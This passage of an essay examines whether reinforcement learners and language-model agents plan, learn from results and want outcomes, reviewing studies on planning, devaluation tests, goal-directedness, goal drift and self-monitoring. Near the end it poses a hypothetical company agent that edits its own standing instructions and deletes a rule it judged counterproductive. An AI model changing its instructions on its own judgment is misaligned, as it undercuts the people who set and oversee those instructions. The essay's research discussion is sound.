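R is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one door in a game brings no points but leads to a room where the best move is worth 10, and another door brings 3 points and then nothing. With γ at 0.9, the value of the first door climbs toward 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the network learns to pass up the 3 points without ever predicting what lies behind the first door.

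MuZero (2020) learns a model of the game and searches through it before each move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of an agent that plans at decision time in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers have built many kinds of learned model since these two systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" now covers learned simulators, video generators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Because a program that only generates video can be called a world model, the label no longer implies that a system compares possible actions.

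The devaluation test separates these systems differently. Engineers often freeze a network after training, so its weights no longer change. Suppose a coin that used to earn 10 points now loses 10. DQN uses reward only to adjust its weights, so a frozen DQN that sees the same screen will make the same move and take the coin. It will keep doing so, whereas a model-free rat slows down when the pellets stop coming.

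Butlin also describes R-Max, a model-based learner that keeps one table of what follows each action and another of how much reward each situation brings. If an engineer changes the coin's entry from 10 to −10, R-Max avoids the coin at its next calculation. The robots with a consequence engine are similar, because the part that judges outcomes is separate from the part that predicts them. A programmer can set the judging part to keep the robot safe or to protect another robot that stands in for a person. MuZero's model, however, learned to predict rewards along with everything else. If its learning were frozen, MuZero would keep planning routes to the coin. So a planner can fail the devaluation test, which Dennett's description of Popperian creatures did not rule out.

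This comparison is harder on the machines than the usual test is on rats, because the rats get a chance to learn that the pellets are bad. A fairer version would let the network learn the coin's new value in a separate game, then return it to the original one without further training. A model-free learner that kept its values in a table would behave as before, but a neural network might not, because it uses the same weights for different screens, and learning about one can change its response to another. If the network avoided the coin, researchers would still have to find out whether it had worked out the consequences or whether the separate game had only changed its response through the shared weights.

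### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the game using only rewards, without a model of the rules. The network does several rounds of computation before each move and carries its internal state over to the next. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for a design with built-in simulation of future moves.

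Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to think, and their network did all three. For example, when they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the delay.

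This is suggestive, but a set of complicated rules of thumb might also produce better moves after more computation. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a network of the same design. For each square of the board, every layer of the network holds 32 numbers in memory. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the 32 numbers for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. They asked two questions about every square:

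- From which direction will the player next step onto it, if ever?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off it, if ever?

The probes were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute a good route by itself, whether or not the network had one.

The answers for a whole board, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

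A network may hold information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the arrows. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction they wanted. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route, and they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

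| Layer they changed | Player took the long path | With random patterns | Player pushed the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the network's moves depend on something like a plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans by predicting their consequences is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples in which a route changed. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

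"Model-free" therefore describes how researchers trained the network, not necessarily how it chooses. Reward shaped it as it would a Skinnerian creature, but it seems to choose like a Popperian one. An animal could likewise learn from reward and still choose as a Popperian creature does.

Bush and colleagues changed the network's route but not the value of reaching a target. If reaching one target lowered the score, a network with frozen weights would still receive the same board as input, and it would presumably plan a route there as before.

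| Question | Consequence-engine robot | Frozen DQN | Frozen MuZero | Frozen Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors? | Yes, every half second | Yes, from each new screen | Yes, by searching again | Yes, after each move |
| Learns from results? | No | Only during training | Only during training | Only during training |
| Stops seeking an outcome that has lost its value? | Only if a programmer changes how it judges outcomes | No | No | No, unless the board shows the change |
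| Acts on an expectation? | Yes | Only through stored values | Yes | Probably |
| Examines and changes what it pursues? | No | No | No | No |

### What a capable agent must encode

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *General agents contain world models*, that any sufficiently capable agent has to learn how its environment works. They consider agents that receive a goal as an input, so a person can change what the agents pursue without retraining them. A goal might be to reach one situation, or several in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of steps in the sequence.

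The environment is assumed to have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from any other, and fixed probabilities linking actions to results. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

Their theorem says that an observer can then recover, from the agent's choices alone, an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads to a given state. The error is at most

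√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100, and 0.02 for depth 1,000. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore encode more accurate information.

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a robot knows a door that opens on 70 percent of pushes and then shuts again. An experimenter gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or press a right button and then have it open more than six times. The second goal has a 65 percent chance of success, so a good agent presses the right button. If the experimenter changes "six" to "seven", the left button becomes the better choice, with a 62 percent chance. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on roughly 65 to 74 percent of pushes. Using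 more than ten pushes would narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate and improved as the agent learned to reach deeper goals. They also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can do its task perfectly even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

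The result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, under which a heater that is always off counts as a model of the weather. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the assumption that the agent observes everything.

But a model that an observer can recover isn't necessarily one the agent uses, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that only looked up the best action for each goal and situation in an enormous table would still meet the theorem's conditions. So the theorem shows what information a capable agent must have, but showing how an agent chooses takes evidence like the Sokoban interventions. The theorem also doesn't cover DQN, which learns to raise one score and takes no goal as an input.

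### Minimal agents

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense that requires much less than human agency. He starts from Dretske's account, which requires that learning give an inner state its role in controlling behavior. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets this condition but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Training connects its inner pattern for pandas to the output "panda" because the pattern occurs with pictures of pandas.

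AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the right answer for each picture, and its answers have no effect on which picture comes next. DQN's actions do affect what it sees next, and its learning takes this into account, as when the door worth no points gained value from the room behind it. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it learns to produce outputs because of what they lead to over a whole episode. On this view:

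- A frozen DQN is still an agent, because that kind of learning explains its moves.
- A network that copies DQN's moves by supervised learning is not an agent, even if it plays identically.
- A planner that received its model from a programmer is not an agent, because it hasn't learned.

This puts DQN above the robots with a consequence engine, which reverses their order on Dennett's tower. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds a higher grade for reinforcement learners that use a model to search ahead, which are capable of something he thinks we can reasonably call action for reasons.

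The verdict on the copy faces the same objection as Dretske's verdict on the copied rat. Butlin answers that accounts based on what a system is doing now have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But this persuades only someone who already thinks DQN is an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what one's actions would bring about as the essential feature of agency. By that standard, the consequence-engine robots have a good claim to be agents and DQN has a poor one.

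A post on the forum LessWrong, *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, objects to the word "agents". Researchers were already using it for trained policies in 1995, before deep learning, so the name is not evidence of what training produces. The warning is fair, but Butlin's argument rests on the difference between the two kinds of learning and doesn't depend on the name.

A more serious limit is that Butlin's kind of goal requires little. He says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed action and habit, so an overtrained rat could still count as an agent when it presses for a pellet it would refuse. Similarly, a frozen DQN that keeps collecting a coin even though the coin lowers its score has a goal in Butlin's sense, because its training favored actions that raised the score. But its stored values don't refer to the coin, just as the rat's don't refer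 to pellets, so it can be a minimal agent without meeting the working definition of wanting.

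## Language models and language-model agents on the ladders

DQN learned only by playing games, but a language model's training starts with text that people wrote, much of it about people pursuing goals. If a story begins with Janet wanting a mango, a language model will probably continue it by having her go to the fridge, but we can't infer from this what the model wants. Language models are harder to grade than the Sokoban network because their training text describes the behavior on every rung.

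### Text, training and tools

People use "language model" for at least three kinds of system. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting a neural network's weights so that it predicts the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes base models as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. If someone asks why a program keeps crashing, a base model might answer, or it might add three more questions like those people post on forums.

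Developers then train the base model further on examples of good replies, and usually also by reinforcement, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's rankings or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can change the answer.

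An agent is a trained model running in a loop with tools. To fix a crashing program, for example, it runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again. The model's context is everything it receives as input at a given moment. Text in the context can change what the model does next without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish this kind of change from a change in the weights by using a fresh start, a new conversation that carries nothing over. A change that survives a fresh start is in the weights.

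| Question | Base model | Trained model in conversation | Agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors? | Little reason to expect it | Sometimes, in its written reasoning | Yes, from tool results |
| Learns from results? | Only from results in its context | During training, and from its context | Also from notes it saves, though unevenly |
| Stops seeking an outcome that has lost its value? | Unclear that it seeks one | If someone tells it; otherwise not shown | If someone tells it; otherwise not shown |
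| Acts on an expectation? | Possibly | Yes, at least within a line of verse | Yes, in some tasks |
| Examines and changes what it pursues? | It can write about doing so | It can write about doing so | Not shown beyond its instructions |

### Imitation and instruction

In many of these answers, the model may instead be reproducing descriptions of human behavior from its training text, or pursuing a goal only because the prompt supplied one.

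Schulz and Scheuber propose a test for imitation. In an earlier study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and its score fell after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect anxiety or just a continuation of the text as a person would write it. The test doesn't rule out anxiety in GPT-4, since an anxious model would give the same answers.

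This method works only if the cause is in the context. When the cause is a change in the weights, they suggest comparing the trained model with an untrained copy that reads a description of the training. If reading the description produces the same change, the result is no evidence that training did anything more. Of the 43 studies they reviewed, none that used a language model had run either test. The review covers psychiatric terms and related states, so it isn't evidence about research on planning.

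Researchers can also rely too much on imitation as an explanation. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict words can do nothing else. Natural selection favored monkeys that left offspring, but this doesn't mean that a monkey can only reproduce. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out what training produced.

A goal that comes from the prompt may still be a goal. A gardener who plants roses because her employer asked for them is acting purposively. But she also has wants that explain why she took the job, and a model's obeying an instruction is not evidence that it has comparable wants.

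### Trial and error with fixed weights

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made for trial and error, consisting of games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine what earlier ones taught. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which removes many cues that a model could match to its training text. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything lowers the score.

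People could solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 37-point gap comes from how the two harnesses handled the model's context, so the score depends on both the model and its harness.

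This is strong evidence of learning from results within a task, but training could also explain it, a concern the designers raised about their earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once used the right numbers for the colors in those puzzles although the prompt didn't contain them, which suggests that its training data included many similar puzzles. The best protection is to test on private games that differ from all the public ones.

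Solving a level also doesn't require much understanding. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that recorded the screens it had seen and systematically tried untested actions. With no training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version and beat the language models of the time. A high score for using few actions is therefore more informative than a solved level.

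ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities its games test. However, each game's designer has already decided what counts as winning, so the player has to discover a goal rather than choose one.

Agents do worse at noticing that a familiar method has stopped working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models scheduling tasks with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked reliably. At certain points the reliable group changed without warning, and the agents could learn this only from failed calls. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so a share of one half after each of two changes gives 0.25.

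| Model | Score | Score with an instruction to switch after failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's low first score is misleading. It often called several groups at once, so it still completed 87 percent of its turns after the first change to a group that had never worked before, compared with 39 percent for Gemini. The instruction was to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow this policy but didn't adopt it unprompted. The prompt matters most here, because someone who saw only the second column might credit the model with a strategy that the experimenter had written.

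An instruction can also make an agent less flexible. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had models choose repeatedly between two rock-paper-scissors opponents, one much easier to beat. After 40 rounds, the easier opponent became the harder one. Only some of the models had a rule in their prompt. People who follow a rule are often slow to notice that circumstances have changed, and the study reports the same pattern in ChatGPT.

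### Planning a rhyme and a route

Anthropic's researchers looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", which doesn't rhyme.

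The model may well have learned this ability from the many couplets in its training text, but that explains only its origin. The interventions show that an expected last word shapes the words before it. It is less clear whether the model compares the options. A process in which two candidates are active and one wins could be what Sloman calls proto-deliberative.

Evidence about route planning is more mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, cross grids with walls, and trained decoders to read its plans from its internal activity. Before the model reasoned in writing, a decoder predicted its next move 41.5 percent of the time and all of its next five moves 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing five moves. After the written reasoning,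 accuracy rose to 66.5 percent for the next move but fell for moves further ahead.

Researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so some errors may come from a faulty map rather than from failing to pursue the goal. Some of these moves probably fit the decoded map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Changing the activity at a single layer, where a decoder could read the map, didn't reliably change the model's moves. The evidence that the Sokoban network uses its plans is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-OSS-20B does.

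The kind of training may matter too. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes mathematically why models trained on example plans learn which steps tend to occur together. If example routes often mention both the museum and the station, a model might send someone directly from one to the other even though no road connects them. Reinforcement learning can penalize a route that fails.

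A model can also make a good prediction and not use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap. In some games, models can predict an opponent's next move, or explain that the players should take turns, but then fail to act accordingly. Judged by the fourth of the five questions, such a model has an expectation but doesn't act on it.

### When the outcome loses its value

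*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 seemed to choose by working out consequences in the two-step game. But the game had been in print since 2011, so GPT-3 may have seen it in training, and a learner that stores values for remembered situations can also look like a planner.

Schulz and Scheuber have designed but not run a devaluation test for a language-model agent. They would reward the agent for particular responses to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. Then they would make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. The agent would get no feedback in the final test, for the same reason that Manusky and colleagues gave their mice no drink.

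Telling an agent that an outcome has lost its value makes the test too easy. If a user tells an agent that she no longer needs the report it is writing, a competent agent will stop. Its behavior then depends on the outcome's current value to the user. A frozen DQN cannot do this, since nobody can tell it that coins are now bad. But the language model may just be following a new instruction.

A stricter version of the test would not tell the agent in words that the outcome had lost its value. The agent could instead learn this in a separate game, as with DQN. If it then stopped seeking the outcome in the original game, researchers could repeat the test with a copy that had only read about the training. If the copy also stopped, imitation would remain a good explanation.

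Schulz and Scheuber designed their test to compare two theories of compulsive behavior, and they expect text about habits to predict some of the results. They therefore put most weight on an intervention that would silence the pathway from cue to response, if researchers can find one. The agent would receive the same words with and without the intervention, so imitation couldn't explain a difference in its behavior.

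Older experiments suggest that language models sometimes favor an option because it beat its earlier alternatives, even when a new alternative pays more. Suppose option A pays 60 and has always appeared beside one paying 50, while option B pays 80 and has always appeared beside one paying 90. B pays more than A, but only A was the better option in its original pair. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B tended to favor options like A when the pairs changed. Telling the models to think about expected outcomes greatly reduced the bias, as it does in people. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found a similar bias in several models. These models are now old, so the experiments are more useful as a template for testing current systems than as a description of them.

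### Keeping at a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

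A longer horizon needn't mean that a model pursues its goal more persistently. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, a horizon of 214 minutes implies about an 18 percent chance of failure per hour of human work, and a horizon of 16 hours implies about 4 percent. So a horizon could grow more than fourfold just because each step became more reliable.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

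GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, to build the tallest possible tower. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has an error of about 10 percent. Two random blocks average 15 cm. If a separate test shows that a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.6 cm, it scores 1.6/2 = 0.8, which is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of. A model that measures poorly still scores 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

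Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs of each task at each of three sizes. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to build two towers of equal height, measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 cm, the tallest a block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

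This is evidence that pursuing a goal differs from being able to reach it. But Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly and keep answers short, so a model that measures only once may be pursuing those goals well. One way to check would be to let the models take several readings with one short command. A model that had measured once to save time or space should then measure more, while a model that had failed to use its ability might not.

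Goals in the prompt can also lose influence during a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time, and note that the shifts can be too gradual to spot easily.

### Preferences that the prompt doesn't supply

Arghal and colleagues found that their agent had a slight tendency to pick up keys that its instructions didn't explain. In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67 percent of the time. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This is easy to test by calling the object a pebble instead,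 because the key was only a letter whose meaning the prompt explained. If the tendency disappeared, that would show that the word "key" had caused it.

Preferences are better evidence of wanting if they stay the same across situations. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. But a model's choices can also be consistent because the opinions on such matters expressed in its training text are stable.

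Other studies have found that models' choices change with how a task is presented. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models divide money between themselves and another player. Most preferred an equal split, and they disliked inequality more than people usually do in such experiments. This preference changed when the researchers hid the game's social setting or added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The first result suggests that the word "share" may partly explain the preference for equal splits, although people's choices also depend on how a game is described.

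In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and several colleagues (2026) adapted a decision task designed for people. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the agents responded to minor cues much more strongly than people did. If an agent's choice of product depends on such cues, the choice is weak evidence that the agent wants that product.

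Models also choose goals differently from people. In one game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and switching animals empties the net. If a net holds 50 animals and a player with 10 crabs can now catch either 2 crabs or 10 octopuses a turn, finishing with crabs would take 20 turns, while starting over with octopuses would take 5. People tend to persist with the original animal for too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, filled fewer nets than people and picked the best alternative less reliably when they switched. These differences are some evidence against simple imitation, particularly for Centaur, but they aren't evidence that either model has goals of its own.

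*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task. The agents showed patterns typical of their model, and all fell into cycles of reflecting and planning. The researchers think training on human text is the most plausible explanation. The agent loop also keeps prompting the model for more output, so some activity will appear whether or not the model has anything to pursue.

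*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots, provided we understand these in undemanding terms and leave consciousness aside. It answers critics who cite failures on slightly altered tasks. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", for example, but they receive words in chunks and not as letters, so the mistake may be closer to a problem of perception than of thought. This is a good reason not to infer too much from isolated failures, but it is a weaker defense when a model's choices change while the outcomes stay the same, because the working definition ties a want to an outcome. An agent fixing a program comes closer to meeting the definition because it combines a represented goal with what it has found out about the code, though the goal lasts only as long as the instruction does.

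### Self-monitoring

Written reasoning lets a model use words to examine its own steps, an ability Dennett reserved for Gregorian creatures. But what a model writes about itself can be wrong. In the 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and, in parallel, working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Imitation explains that answer better than self-examination does, but the researchers could tell only because they had examined the model's internal computation.

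*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether a model can notice a change to its own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that represented a concept, inserted it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. The prompt contained no hint of the concept, but the inserted pattern itself makes the model more likely to mention it. The cases in which the model reported something odd before naming the concept are therefore stronger evidence.

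Monitoring counts as meta-management only if it changes what the system does. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly noted that it should measure its blocks again, but the note had no effect. An agent that changes its approach after reading its own notes comes closer to meta-management. Coding agents often do this, but they are usually changing the means to a goal that someone else set.

To pass the fifth question, an agent would have to change its goal. Suppose a company's agent can edit the file of its standing instructions, which include a rule to answer every complaint within an hour. The agent finds that fast answers are making customers angrier, and it deletes the rule. If the file also includes an instruction to keep customers happy, the agent has dropped one goal to serve another, as the woken sleeper does when he keeps quiet to avoid a rock through the window. Researchers could remove that instruction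 and see whether the agent still deletes the rule. If it did, they would have to look for the reason in its training.

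## Whether rungs drawn from animals fit trained systems

If a trained agent deleted one of its own standing instructions, that act would rank near the top of almost any ladder of purposive behavior. If a person gave up a rule she had lived by, we could safely guess that she also gets hungry, learns from burns and blinks when dust flies at her face. We could not safely guess any of these things about the agent.

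The guesses work for people because animal ladders rest on the assumption that evolution builds each higher grade on the lower ones and keeps them. Godfrey-Smith mentions that a new capacity might instead replace an old one, but assumes for his argument that capacities accumulate. Among animals, the evidence that higher grades include the lower ones is fairly good up through learning from reward.

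Developers build language-model agents in roughly the reverse order. Pretraining comes first and supplies words, along with the methods and arguments that people have written down. Reinforcement learning comes next, followed by the tool loop that lets an agent correct its errors. The system has no body to keep warm or fed. A frozen model can therefore explain why people avoid a food that once made them ill, although it has never been ill and its failures do not change its weights.

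We can't use a ladder based on animals to predict one ability of a trained system from another. An animal that plans almost certainly learns from reward too, but a model that can plan a rhyme may keep calling a tool that has stopped working. This isn't a counterexample to the ladder as a description of animals, because the model isn't part of their family tree.

### What training corresponds to

Dennett's tower also relies on the distinction between evolution and learning, which is clear for animals but unclear for models. A model's weights change during pretraining and again during reinforcement training, then usually stay fixed while people use it. To place the model on a floor of the tower, we have to decide which of these changes count as evolution and which as learning.

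In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use internet text to give a network a starting point for later training. The comparison is partly apt. Every running copy of a model has the same weights, much as members of a species share most of their genes, and a conversation doesn't change the weights, just as a monkey's life mostly doesn't change its genes. An animal's experience may still affect what its offspring inherit. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2014 report by Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler that mice passed on a conditioned fear of an odor to their offspring and grand-offspring through sperm.

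Unlike natural selection, pretraining has no population whose members live or die, and developers choose the test. That choice makes pretraining closer to breeding, which *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) lists among the ways people speed up evolution. Pretraining also passes on what individuals learned during their lives, because individuals wrote the training text.

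Training could instead be the model's own past, since one network changes a little at a time in response to examples, as a brain does. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of predicting the next word after "Elephants don't play". An untrained network might rate "purple" as the most likely. Training compares its ratings with the right answer, "chess", and calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. No candidates compete, so this isn't generate-and-test. Godfrey-Smith uses an older term, "instructive", for classical conditioning, which also changes a learner without selection, and the term suits pretraining well. But training involves far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 2 million books, as many as 4,000 people would read at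 500 books each.

Reinforcement training looks more like the learning of a Skinnerian creature, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether to call it learning or evolution. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out a formal connection between simple reinforcement learning and natural selection. Suppose half of 100 monkeys feed at noon and half in the morning, and that noon feeders leave two surviving offspring each while the others leave one. Over two generations, the share of noon feeders rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5. If a single monkey starts out equally likely to feed at either time, and each day's rewards double the weight it gives to noon, its chance of feeding at noon rises in the same sequence.

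Others think training is like neither evolution nor learning. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls that he, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that language models are cultural and social technologies rather than autonomous agents. On this view, a model is more like a library or a pair of scissors than a monkey.

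Take a chat model with fixed weights that answers a question straight away, without tools. Its floor depends on the match we choose.

| What training corresponds to | The model's own life | Its floor on Dennett's tower |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution throughout | The conversation | Darwinian |
| Evolution in pretraining, individual learning in reinforcement | Reinforcement training and the conversation | Skinnerian |
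| Individual learning throughout | All its training and the conversation | Skinnerian, after a stage something like classical conditioning |
| Neither | None | None, though its users gain a Gregorian tool |

If the same model works out the controls of an unfamiliar game by trial and error within a conversation, it becomes Skinnerian even if we treat all its training as evolution. If it instead writes out several answers and rejects the bad ones before replying, it looks Popperian. If we treat its training as evolution, it would then be a Popperian creature that had never learned from reward, which isn't possible in a nested tower.

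None of these comparisons is close enough to settle which rung is the model's lowest. The choice among them matters less if we grade a particular act and name the process that produced it. It is useful to know that reinforcement made a certain reply more likely and that a user's complaint won't lastingly change that tendency, whether we compare the reinforcement to an animal's evolution or to its early learning.

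Pretraining does not settle what a language model's function is, even if it is the closest thing the model has to evolution. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare language models to Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner until children began playing with it and the manufacturer added colors and molds. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but the makers seem not to have altered it for that use, so its function stayed the same. By this standard, a model that developers further train to answer questions has a function beyond predicting the next word.

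### The argument from missing needs

Some critics argue that a trained system cannot want anything because it lacks the lower rungs. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) contrasts algorithms with living cells. A cell uses its genes to make enzymes, which copy and read the genes and help to make more enzymes. It must keep doing this or fall apart, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it, and things around it are good or bad for it depending on whether they help. An algorithm does no work to stay in existence. People can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it performs, and a person supplies its objective. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

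If a robot that drives back to its charging dock runs out of battery, someone can charge it a week later and it will carry on as before, but nobody can revive a bacterium that has starved to death.

The weakest part of Jaeger's case is the claim that goals from outside a system don't count. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's swimming, and the bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel swam toward a chemical they couldn't use. Jaeger could reply that selection, unlike a programmer, has no purposes to impose, but this difference in where the goals come from doesn't explain why a bacterium could want something and a programmed system couldn't.

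Jaeger also argues that organisms must work out which parts of an unclear world matter to them, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" where its data and objective define every problem in advance. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without explanation, challenge this claim, although Jaeger could answer that the games' designers had already fixed the goal.

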